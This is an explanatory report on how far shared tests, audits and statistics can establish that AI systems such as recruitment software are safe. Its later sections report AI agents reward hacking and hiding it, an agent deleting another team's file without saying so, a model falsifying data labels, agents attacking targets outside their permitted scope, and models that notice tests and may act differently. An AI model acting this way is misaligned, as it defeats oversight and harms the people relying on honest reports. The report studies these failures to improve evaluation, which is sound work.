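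The obvious weakness is that providers do much of this work themselves. Hartmann and colleagues cite the argument that self-assessment before the sale and monitoring after it do not give enough oversight, and the question of who will audit the internal auditors. Even when a firm's testing procedure is in perfect order, an auditor also needs a way to tell whether the results are good enough. Mökander and colleagues largely accept both points. They asked legislators above all to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and to strengthen the safeguards where providers assess themselves.

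### Common ground

Everyone in this dispute thinks a failed test has some value. If the stadium cameras keep mixing up women from one group under floodlights, and the tester has ruled out mistakes in the labels or the scoring, the provider has a fault to fix. An auditor would ask how the fault got through, and a sceptic would ask what happened to the women at the gate.

All sides also accept that a pass is not enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that evaluations are useful but can't determine by themselves whether a product is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends standard benchmarks only as a possible starting point, since a top-ranked model may still fail once a company adds its own data and filters. Becker's PTB slides on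 medical AI, *The METRIC-Framework*, place quantitative tests beside technical documentation, quality management and risk management.

There is some agreement about the current state of AI testing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation and repeatability, and that benchmarks and audits often have weak validity, meaning that they may not measure what they are supposed to. Advocates of shared tests can cite the lack of standardisation and repeatability, while sceptics can cite the weak validity.

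### Where they part

The disagreement comes down to five questions on which evidence could change minds.

Every suite has a limited number of items, and the recruitment program will process applicants unlike any of them. Advocates of shared tests rely on statistics to infer an upper limit on the error rate from a sample. Sceptics ask whom the sample represents. Advocates of auditing tend to reason like the notified bodies that examined software makers' procedures because they could not test the software exhaustively.

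A system might also pass without having the quality the test is meant to measure, for instance because its developer trained it on leaked test items. The usual defences are keeping test items secret and setting rules of conduct. How well these work, and whether an auditor would catch what they miss, are empirical questions.

The step from the test to real use is probably the hardest to study, because few rejected applicants learn that a program ranked them, let alone that it ranked them wrongly.

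Testers may be biased, since providers often pay them. Hartmann and colleagues warn of "audit washing" by contractors who cater to their clients' interests. They also think testers need to see more than a system's outputs. Auditors hired by the provider face the same temptation to please their client, and they have more room for judgement than a tester following a fixed script.

Finally, audits and monitoring might work better than tests, or they might produce mostly paperwork. The table shows which findings on each question should lead holders of each view to moderate their position.

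| Question | Advocates of shared tests should give ground if | Sceptics should give ground if | Advocates of auditing should give ground if |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a finite sample prove? | Ruling out rare but serious failures takes more items than anyone can afford | Affordable samples of real cases put firm limits on the harms they fear | Affordable samples put firm limits on serious faults without any look at the company |
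| Can a system pass without the quality? | Systems do much better on the suite than on new items of the same kind | Gains on the suite go with equal gains on tests that developers did not expect | Gaming is rare on well-guarded tests, or leaves no trace that an auditor could find |
| Do results carry over to use? | Systems with good grades do as much harm as systems with poor ones | Grades predict harm across different employers and groups of applicants | Grades still predict harm years later, after many updates |
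| Are testers independent, and do they see enough? | Paid testers pass systems that unpaid testers fail, or deeper access often reveals serious faults that the outputs did not | Testers reach the same verdict whoever pays, and groups that represent applicants can repeat the test | Auditors hired by the provider are more lenient than testers with a fixed script |
| Do audits and monitoring do better? | They regularly catch serious faults in systems that passed | Shared tests find as many harms as investigations among the people affected | Companies with clean audits release as many faulty systems as other companies |

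## How much a finite number of passed tests can prove

No finite test suite can show that a program never fails. If the recruitment program misreads one application in 5,000, it still has about an 82% chance of passing every item in a suite of 1,000. Statistical methods can set an upper limit on its failure rate, but only if the test items come from the same population as real applications and each one provides separate evidence.

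### The ceiling after a clean run

If the program's failure rate is *p* and testers draw *n* applications at random from those that employers actually receive, the chance that the program handles all of them correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A program that fails 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of handling 299 applications in a row correctly. So after 299 passes, either the failure rate is below 1% or the testers have seen a result that had less than a 5% chance of happening.

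To find the ceiling for any number of items, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Items passed without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures this still allows per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
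| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many items. The last column gives upper bounds, which *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, distinguishes from measurements. The true numbers may be far lower.

The 95% means that a tester who always uses this formula will set the ceiling too low at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular program has a 95% chance of being below the ceiling, because that chance also depends on how good the program was likely to be before anyone tested it.

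Most pass marks allow some failures, and the ceiling then lies above the rate the testers observed. The invented script for paired CVs allowed 20 mismatches in 2,000 pairs. A program with exactly 20 has an observed rate of 1%, but its true rate could be as high as 1.45%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the script could allow at most 12. The face verification script has the same weakness. Its limit was 2%, but 20 wrong rejections among 1,000 people in a group show only that the rate is below about 2.9%.

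A stricter limit also fails more good programs. A program that fails once in 2,000 applications, half as often as a 0.1% limit allows, has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 items without a failure. Its provider could reasonably ask for a larger suite that permits a few failures. This would cost more, but the result would depend less on luck.

### Items that resemble one another

Test writers often produce items by varying a template. Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompts, made from 100 templates with ten variants each. A program that can handle one variant can probably handle the other nine, so those nine add less evidence than nine unrelated prompts would.

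A common correction divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a template. If *ρ* is 0, each variant counts in full, and if it is 1, all ten variants of a template pass or fail together and count as a single item. If *ρ* is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 1,000 prompts count as about 182. The upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures then rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%.

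Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that putting this reduced number into the formula gives only a rough guide, and recommends the beta-binomial model, which represents the correlation directly. For the same suite, that model gives a ceiling of about 1.0%. With either method, the tester who counted 1,000 separate prompts understates the ceiling by a factor of at least three.

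If a system passes every item, the tester cannot tell whether failures would have come in clusters. The tester has to estimate the correlation from other systems that failed some items, or assume the worst and count each template as a single item. With 100 templates, the ceiling on the failure rate is then about 3%.

Reusing the same people or documents creates the same problem. The face verification script compares 999,000 pairs of different people in each group, but those pairs all come from the same 1,000 people. One person who looks like many of the others could account for dozens of false matches.

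### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much variants and repeated tries matter in practice. The benchmark tested 18 language models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, and those in each family test the same skill with some details changed. Each model answered every prompt six times.

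The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also calculated how often a model would succeed on all 16 tries in a family, four on each prompt, and the same five models averaged 86%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole families.

The 86% does not mean that these models fail 14% of the time. An employer who wants to know how many applicants a program will misjudge needs the single-try rate. The stricter figure matters more when a job requires many correct steps in a row, or when users expect a system to repeat a correct result.

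The results also help estimate how many independent items a test suite contains. If all 16 tries were independent, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score of 97.8% would get through a family only 70% of the time. It managed 92.4%, because when it failed a prompt it usually failed on every try. Running the same prompt again therefore added little evidence about how many prompts the model could handle. Good variants of a prompt add more, because results on different prompts in a family were much less closely related, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 among the top 12 models. At those values, the 1,000 prompts from 100 templates would count as roughly 360 to 550 independent prompts, and the ceiling on the failure rate would be 0.5% to 0.8%.

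Sometimes a single variant of a prompt accounts for most of the failures. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. It produced 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. A tester who used only one of those three might have concluded that the models had mastered the task.

Kelly and colleagues included a prompt in the benchmark only if at least one model in a trial panel had failed it, so the benchmark is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. These percentages are therefore not failure rates for everyday use. Individual human testers got about 91% of the original prompts right, and nobody measured how consistent they were across variants.

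Testers also need to say whether they are counting prompts or answers. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model. Anthropic used 328 prompts and sampled five answers to each. For four prompts, the model gave at least one answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, but the card does not give the number of harmful answers among all 1,640. That number would be closer to what users would experience.

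### Small groups and unrepresentative items

A suite can put a much higher ceiling on the failure rate for a small group than on the overall rate. If the program passes all 3,000 items, the overall ceiling is 0.1%. But if only 30 of those items concern applicants who use a wheelchair, the ceiling for them is about 9.5%. A program that wrongly rejected one in twenty of them would still have about a 21% chance of passing all 30 items. With 20 items the ceiling is 13.9%, and *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the same figure for an AI evaluation method that made no errors in a small test.

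Bringing the ceiling for one group down to 0.1% takes 2,995 items about that group. Being 95% confident about 20 groups at once takes more items per group, because each ceiling has its own chance of being wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes a similar problem with software that must stay below a separate limit for each kind of critical error. One of its solutions is to divide up the permitted 5% chance of a mistake. With 20 groups, each gets 0.25%, which doubles the number of items needed per group to about 6,000. The whole suite then needs about 120,000 items, unless some of them can serve for more than one group.

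The ceiling applies to the population the test items came from. Suppose photographed CVs make up 1% of the 3,000-item suite but 20% of real applications. The program passes all 30 of them, so its failure rate on photographed CVs could be as high as 9.5%. Among a million real applications, 200,000 would have photographed CVs, and the program could misread 19,000 of these, while an employer who relied on the overall ceiling of 0.1% would expect at most 1,000 failures.

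If the suite contained no photographed CVs, the program could pass it and still fail on every photographed CV in use. Kaur makes the general point that passing every test puts no limit on failures in use unless something links the test items to real inputs. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. Most people who use chatbots are not attacking them, however, so prompts unlike ordinary queries may still resemble real attacks.

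Testers can account for known differences by calculating a separate ceiling for each kind of input and weighting it by how often that input occurs in real use, but this method can't cover kinds of input that nobody thought of.

### Aircraft, cars and very rare failures

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before anyone proposed a test suite for recruitment software. A common requirement for critical airliner systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from each system over 30 years.

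Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, there is an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours before its first failure. A tester would therefore need to observe a billion hours of failure-free operation to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a billion more.

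In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA's Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten that to 114 years, but a good estimate would require more than one failure.

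Testing self-driving cars presents the same difficulty. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) found that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

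These results still leave room for useful tests of most systems listed in Annex III. Nobody expects a recruitment program to make only one mistake in a billion decisions, and a tester can run thousands of CVs through it in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers could demonstrate very high reliability for a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. The limits matter more for AI that decides whether lift doors may close, or for a chatbot that might very rarely give someone workable instructions for a weapon.

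Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can feasibly gather. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment could detect a wrong answer. The same doubt applies when an AI model judges another model's answers. If the judge misses half of all failures, a run of 2,995 items with nothing flagged supports a ceiling of 0.2% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%.

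### Getting more from fewer tests

Testers usually know something about a system before they start, and this knowledge can reduce the number of test items they need. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a cautious way to use it. The assessor states a limited belief, for example 80% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000. The assessor then considers all the more detailed sets of beliefs that fit this statement and uses the one least favourable to the system.

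For the recruitment program, that belief would reduce the number of items it must pass without a failure, for 95% confidence in a failure rate below 0.1%, from 2,995 to about 1,730. With 90% prior confidence, the assessor would need about 830 items, but with 50%, about 3,270, which is more than the simple formula requires. The comparison is not exact, because confidence here means the probability that the rate is below 0.1%, but it shows that a weak prior belief doesn't reduce the testing needed.

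Advocates of auditing have a strong argument here, because an audit could justify the prior confidence, but only if it has a track record. If a developer's methods have produced a sound product ten times out of ten and nothing else is known, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used gives a 92% chance that the eleventh will be sound. Even that assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and they knew of no good measure of similarity for software. In 2011 they complained that hardly anyone collected evidence on how well recommended practices worked, and an auditor who reports 90% confidence without such evidence is guessing.

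The tests must also be run on the version on sale, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. If the Ghent firm replaces the language model inside its program, the 1,730 tests it passed were run on the old version. Those passes may still justify some confidence in the new version, but the firm would have to explain why.

Testers can also look for the faults they consider most likely. Kaur compares random prompts with a campaign by skilled attackers that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It could take about 4,400 random prompts to get the same evidence, if an unsafe system fails on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000. These figures are illustrative, and the advantage disappears if the attackers succeed almost as often against safe systems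 as against unsafe ones.

Testers can learn how well a campaign finds faults by trying it on a system with a known fault. For the recruitment program, an engineer could make a copy that deducts three points for foreign names and see whether the testers notice. The testers should also check how often they report faults in a sound program. A hundred attempts that each build on the last count as one trial, since a single wrong assumption can spoil them all. A campaign that finds no fault gives no failure rate for ordinary use, so it cannot replace the random sample if Article 9 calls for a rate.

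Small suites are still useful for ruling out common faults, but passing every item in one is very little evidence against rare faults. Kaur examined eight well-known suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven were large enough to put a ceiling of 1% on a system's failure rate if it passed every item, assuming the items were independent. None was large enough to put the ceiling at 0.1%. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure, and a 12% chance of passing 2,100.

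If the required failure rate is too low to demonstrate, engineers can design the rest of the system so that the software doesn't have to meet it. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs greater reliability must have separate safety mechanisms. A recruitment firm could similarly have a person check the program's rejections, although this helps only if that person often notices its mistakes.

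### What a pass mark should state

Article 9 requires "probabilistic thresholds" but leaves the numbers to the provider. A threshold such as "99.9% correct" is too vague. On 10,000 items it would allow ten failures, and the true failure rate could then be as high as 0.17%. For the test with paired CVs, a usable threshold would specify at least the following, here with invented values:

- **Failure:** two CVs that differ only in the name receive scores more than one point apart.
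- **Claim:** this happens in fewer than one pair in 1,000, with 95% confidence.
- **Sample:** 10,000 pairs, each made from a different application, with at most four failures.
- **Population:** a random selection of applications that Belgian employers received for office jobs in the past year.
- **Groups:** 2,000 pairs for each of five groups of names, with a failure rate below 0.5% in each group.
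- **Version:** the exact program and settings on sale.

A program with a true failure rate of one in 5,000 would pass the overall limit about 95% of the time. At most four failures in one group's 2,000 pairs would also support the claim for that group, but the same result in all five groups would not support the claim for all five at once with the same confidence. If several pairs came from the same application or template, the provider would have to count the full set as fewer than 10,000 pairs and explain how it calculated the lower number.

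For some failures, no practical number of tests can show that the failure rate is as low as safety requires. Kaur recommends that developers say so in these cases and name the other evidence they rely on. In the technical documentation for AI that controls lift doors, the provider could report the upper limit on the failure rate that the tests established and explain which mechanical safeguard covers the remaining risk.

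## How a system can pass a shared test without being safer

The upper limits on failure rates hold only if the system is tested once, the test items are new to it, and it behaves the same way in the test as in use. A provider may submit version after version until one passes. Test items may leak into the training data, or engineers may tune the system to the test. Some AI models also detect signs that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. In each case, the score can improve while the system treats applicants as badly as before.

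### Trying until a version passes

Suppose the firm in Ghent builds 20 variants of its recruitment program, each of which misreads 1% of applications, and submits them one after another to a suite of 299 items. If each has an independent 5% chance of a clean run, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The firm can then sell the lucky variant and accurately report that it passed the test. It may not realise that the variant passed by luck. A firm that makes a small repair after every failure and resubmits can also pass this way if the repairs do nothing.

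Attempts are more independent when the test uses new items each time, and then even an unchanged program has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. If the items stay the same, an unchanged program gets the same result every time unless its outputs are partly random, so only variants that misread different applications have a new chance of passing.

Testers can correct for this kind of luck only if they know the number of attempts. They then divide the permitted 5% among attempts instead of groups. For 20 attempts the suite needs 597 items instead of 299, and even for 1,000 attempts 986 items would be enough. Notified bodies hear about one another's refusals, but under internal control the firm could run a shared suite every night for a year and file the report from the one run that passed. The technical documentation must include test logs, so an authority might notice the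 other runs if the firm logged them.

The problem gets worse when developers learn from their scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the tester reports the exact score after every attempt. A developer submits 100 sheets of random answers, reverses all the answers on sheets that scored below half, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will get about 60% on this test and 50% on any other. With *n* items and *k* attempts planned in advance, the error in the best score grows roughly like √(log *k* / *n*). If each attempt builds on earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, like √(*k* / *n*).

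Two 2015 papers proposed limiting what each score reveals. In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues had the tester compare the result on held-out data with the result on the developer's own data. If the two roughly agree, the developer gets only the result from its own data. Otherwise, it gets the held-out result with random noise added. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin, so nobody can build on small lucky gains.

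Reusing test sets did less damage to image benchmarks than this theory allowed. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, closely following the original recipes. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. The models' ranking stayed almost the same, and each point gained on the old images went with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. If tuning to the old test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost most of their lead.

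Later work strengthened that conclusion. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributed most of the drop on ImageNet to how the new images were chosen, leaving 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 machine learning competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

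These studies are good evidence for shared tests, but the researchers mostly trained their classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. Language model developers train their models on much of the public internet, which may include the test.

### Test items in the training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways that test items reach the training data. When developers copy large parts of the web, they may collect a benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its solutions. Data sets of questions and answers used for later training may contain similar items. Some developers also add test items on purpose to raise their models' scores.

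*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that measured how much leaked test items raise scores. The researchers trained one copy of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 15,000 ordinary examples, and another on about 10,000 such examples plus three repetitions of every item from six mathematics and science benchmarks. The first copy averaged 42.5% on the six benchmarks and the second 53.3%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61.2%. Training on the leaked items therefore produced more than half of the third copy's gain over the first, with about a ninetieth of the data.

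The score on one mathematics competition rose from 21.7% to 40%, but the score on another did not change. Training on an item three times therefore did not guarantee a correct answer. The experiment added whole benchmarks to the training data, which probably has a larger effect than accidental leakage usually does.

One developer's search of its own data suggests that exact copies are rare. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open language models, reports a scan of all the models' training data for text that overlapped with benchmarks. In the worst-affected part, 0.026% of documents matched, and the developer removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. But even that rate would mean 2,600 matches in a data set of ten million documents, more than the number of items in any of the eight suites that Kaur examined.

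*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that even after copies of test questions are removed from the training data, paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions can still point a model towards the answer. It is hard to say when this stops being leakage, because a model that has seen similar problems may have learned something from them, as a student would. For a safety test, it matters whether the model also refuses dangerous requests unlike any in the suite.

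Outsiders can rarely run such a scan because they do not have the training data. A notified body can demand this data under Annex VII, but a provider that builds an emotion-recognition service on another company's language model may not have access to that model's training data.

### Tuning the system to the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that engineers built to pass a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised the official laboratory test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

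Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, from a different maker, mostly met it. The EU was already preparing on-road tests before the scandal, and from September 2017 it required them for new car models in addition to the laboratory test.

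Developers can also improve their results by choosing which ones to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test several variants privately and withhold the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score would on average be about two standard errors above their true level. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so some of the advantage from choosing the best would have been real.

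Singh and colleagues also estimated that even limited access to the Arena's data could raise a model's score on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of questions, by up to 112% in relative terms. They interpreted this as overfitting to the Arena. This is the opposite of what the image benchmarks showed, perhaps because the developers had more feedback and a commercial reason to use it. The Arena measures what users like, so the effect may differ in size on a safety suite.

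In most tuning, the developer repairs the faults the test found, as the tester hoped. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an early variant with its external biological filters switched off rarely refused the requests in one benchmark. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

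The model may now refuse dangerous requests of this kind in general, or it may refuse mainly those that resemble the benchmark. Testing it on a second set of items, on which OpenAI had received no feedback, could help show which. The same problem will arise under Annex VII, because a notified body that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons. When the maker of the stadium cameras applies again, it will know that its system failed under floodlights, so a fair retest should include other kinds of poor light.

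### Agents that cheat during the test

An AI agent can sometimes satisfy an automatic check without doing the task, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that any work passing the visible tests would count as acceptable. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

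Cheating can inflate pass rates considerably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 attempts checked. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions, which told the models not to cheat, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under them.

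NIST calls one form of this "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. The answers then reach the model during the test instead of during training. Kouremetis notes that NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. The figures are not directly comparable, because NIST counted all logs, including failed attempts. NIST also used older data collected for other purposes, and it warns that its review tool may have missed some cases.

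In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests on leading models. One benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one of them, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. That example comes from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, which also gives these rates:

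| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest results is large enough to matter to anyone choosing an agent. Small differences are less reliable, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

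These findings partly support the advocates of auditing, because this kind of cheating leaves traces. A tester who records only whether the agent passed will miss it, but one who reads the logs has a good chance of finding it. Reading them takes time, and if another model does the reading, it may also misjudge what it finds.

### Models that register a test

When a model detects that it is being tested, researchers call this evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise laboratory emissions tests, whereas a language model may learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use during training, without anyone intending it.

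Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested in several ways, which can give very different results. They can ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test, or count how often it mentions the possibility unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for two successive Anthropic models. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a tester who counted only these would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

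Researchers can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal values of six models. For every model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that it gave a random test prompt a higher score than a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result shows that the information is present in the models but not that they use it, and the probe may partly have picked up differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

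The most detailed recent figures are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released before GPT-6.2 Astra. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested it for deception and sabotage in six simulated environments. According to the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and results, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6%. Such figures depend on the model version and the test. Forkast reported that Apollo had recorded 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 in an earlier round.

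OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that the two performed similarly on most tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the similar scores as a sign that alignment has declined, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time. The scores alone cannot confirm a decline, because they would look the same whether awareness made no difference or hid one.

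Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence on whether that awareness changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Schoen and colleagues did this in 2025 by inserting passages about being tested into a model's reasoning or removing them, and the rate of covert actions changed. The paper also cites a comparison of several models in which those that voiced awareness often behaved more safely, but this is only a correlation, since those models may differ in other ways.

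In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If those runs were a random sample of real use, the true rate would be below about 0.26% with 95% confidence. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model showed high rates of awareness that it was being tested and Apollo had little time for testing. Another 100,000 runs of the same kind would lower the 0.26% bound, but they wouldn't show whether the model behaves the same way when it doesn't think it is being tested.

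Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, the model often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute noted in OpenAI's system card that if the model attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the results are notably weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one. The institute had not yet established whether this was the case.

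OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model never exceeded its authorised target on OpenAI's own test, while the company's previous model exceeded its target 48% of the time. OpenAI designed the test after an incident in July 2026, when its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The two tests use different instructions and tasks, so their results do not contradict each other, but someone who saw only the 0% would not have expected the results of the 60 runs.

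This problem matters most for agents and chatbots. A recruitment program that returns a number for each CV has less opportunity to reason about whether it is being tested. Its testers still face a simpler version of the problem, because invented CVs may look different from real ones and the program may score them differently.

### What the remedies cost

Each remedy deals with some of these problems, and most of them make a test less open or its results harder to compare.

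| Remedy | Mainly helps against | Cost in openness | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | Leakage | Outsiders cannot check the items for errors or bias | Little, while the items stay secret |
| Rotating items | Leakage and learning from scores | Little, if the tester publishes old items | New items may be harder or easier than last year's |
| Limits on attempts | Lucky passes and learning from scores | None | Newer versions may have no result |
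| Unannounced retests | Special versions for the tester | The provider cannot check the set-up beforehand | Systems face different tests on different dates |
| Tests on live traffic | Recognition of the test | Personal data must stay confidential | Each customer's cases are different |

Held-out test items help guard against leakage, but they are hard to keep secret when the system runs on the provider's servers, because the tester has to send them there and the provider could store them. NIST avoids this by running face recognition software on its own computers. Other testers need either a contract that forbids the provider from keeping the items or new items for each round.

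New test items take a lot of work to make, so a tester may have only a few. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to exploit software flaws. Because the items might have leaked, OpenAI built a version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Twenty items are enough to detect a large drop in performance, but far too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

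A limit on attempts is easy to impose and makes a system much less likely to pass by luck. Under NIST's 2019 rule of one submission every four months, 20 attempts would take more than six years. But a provider that has repaired a serious fault may have to wait months to show it. The tester could instead allow more attempts, publish every result, including failures, and increase the number of test items to offset the extra attempts. Neither approach stops a developer from rehearsing privately on similar items.

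For an unannounced retest, the tester can buy access as an ordinary customer and check that the product behaves like the version that passed. This is a strong defence against versions made specially for the test, but a weaker one against a model that recognises the test items as artificial. Tests on live traffic handle that problem better because the tester samples decisions the system has already made for real users. For the recruitment program, experienced recruiters could re-mark 300 real applications without seeing the program's scores. They would need a legal basis for reading the applications, and the program might already have rejected some good applicants by then.

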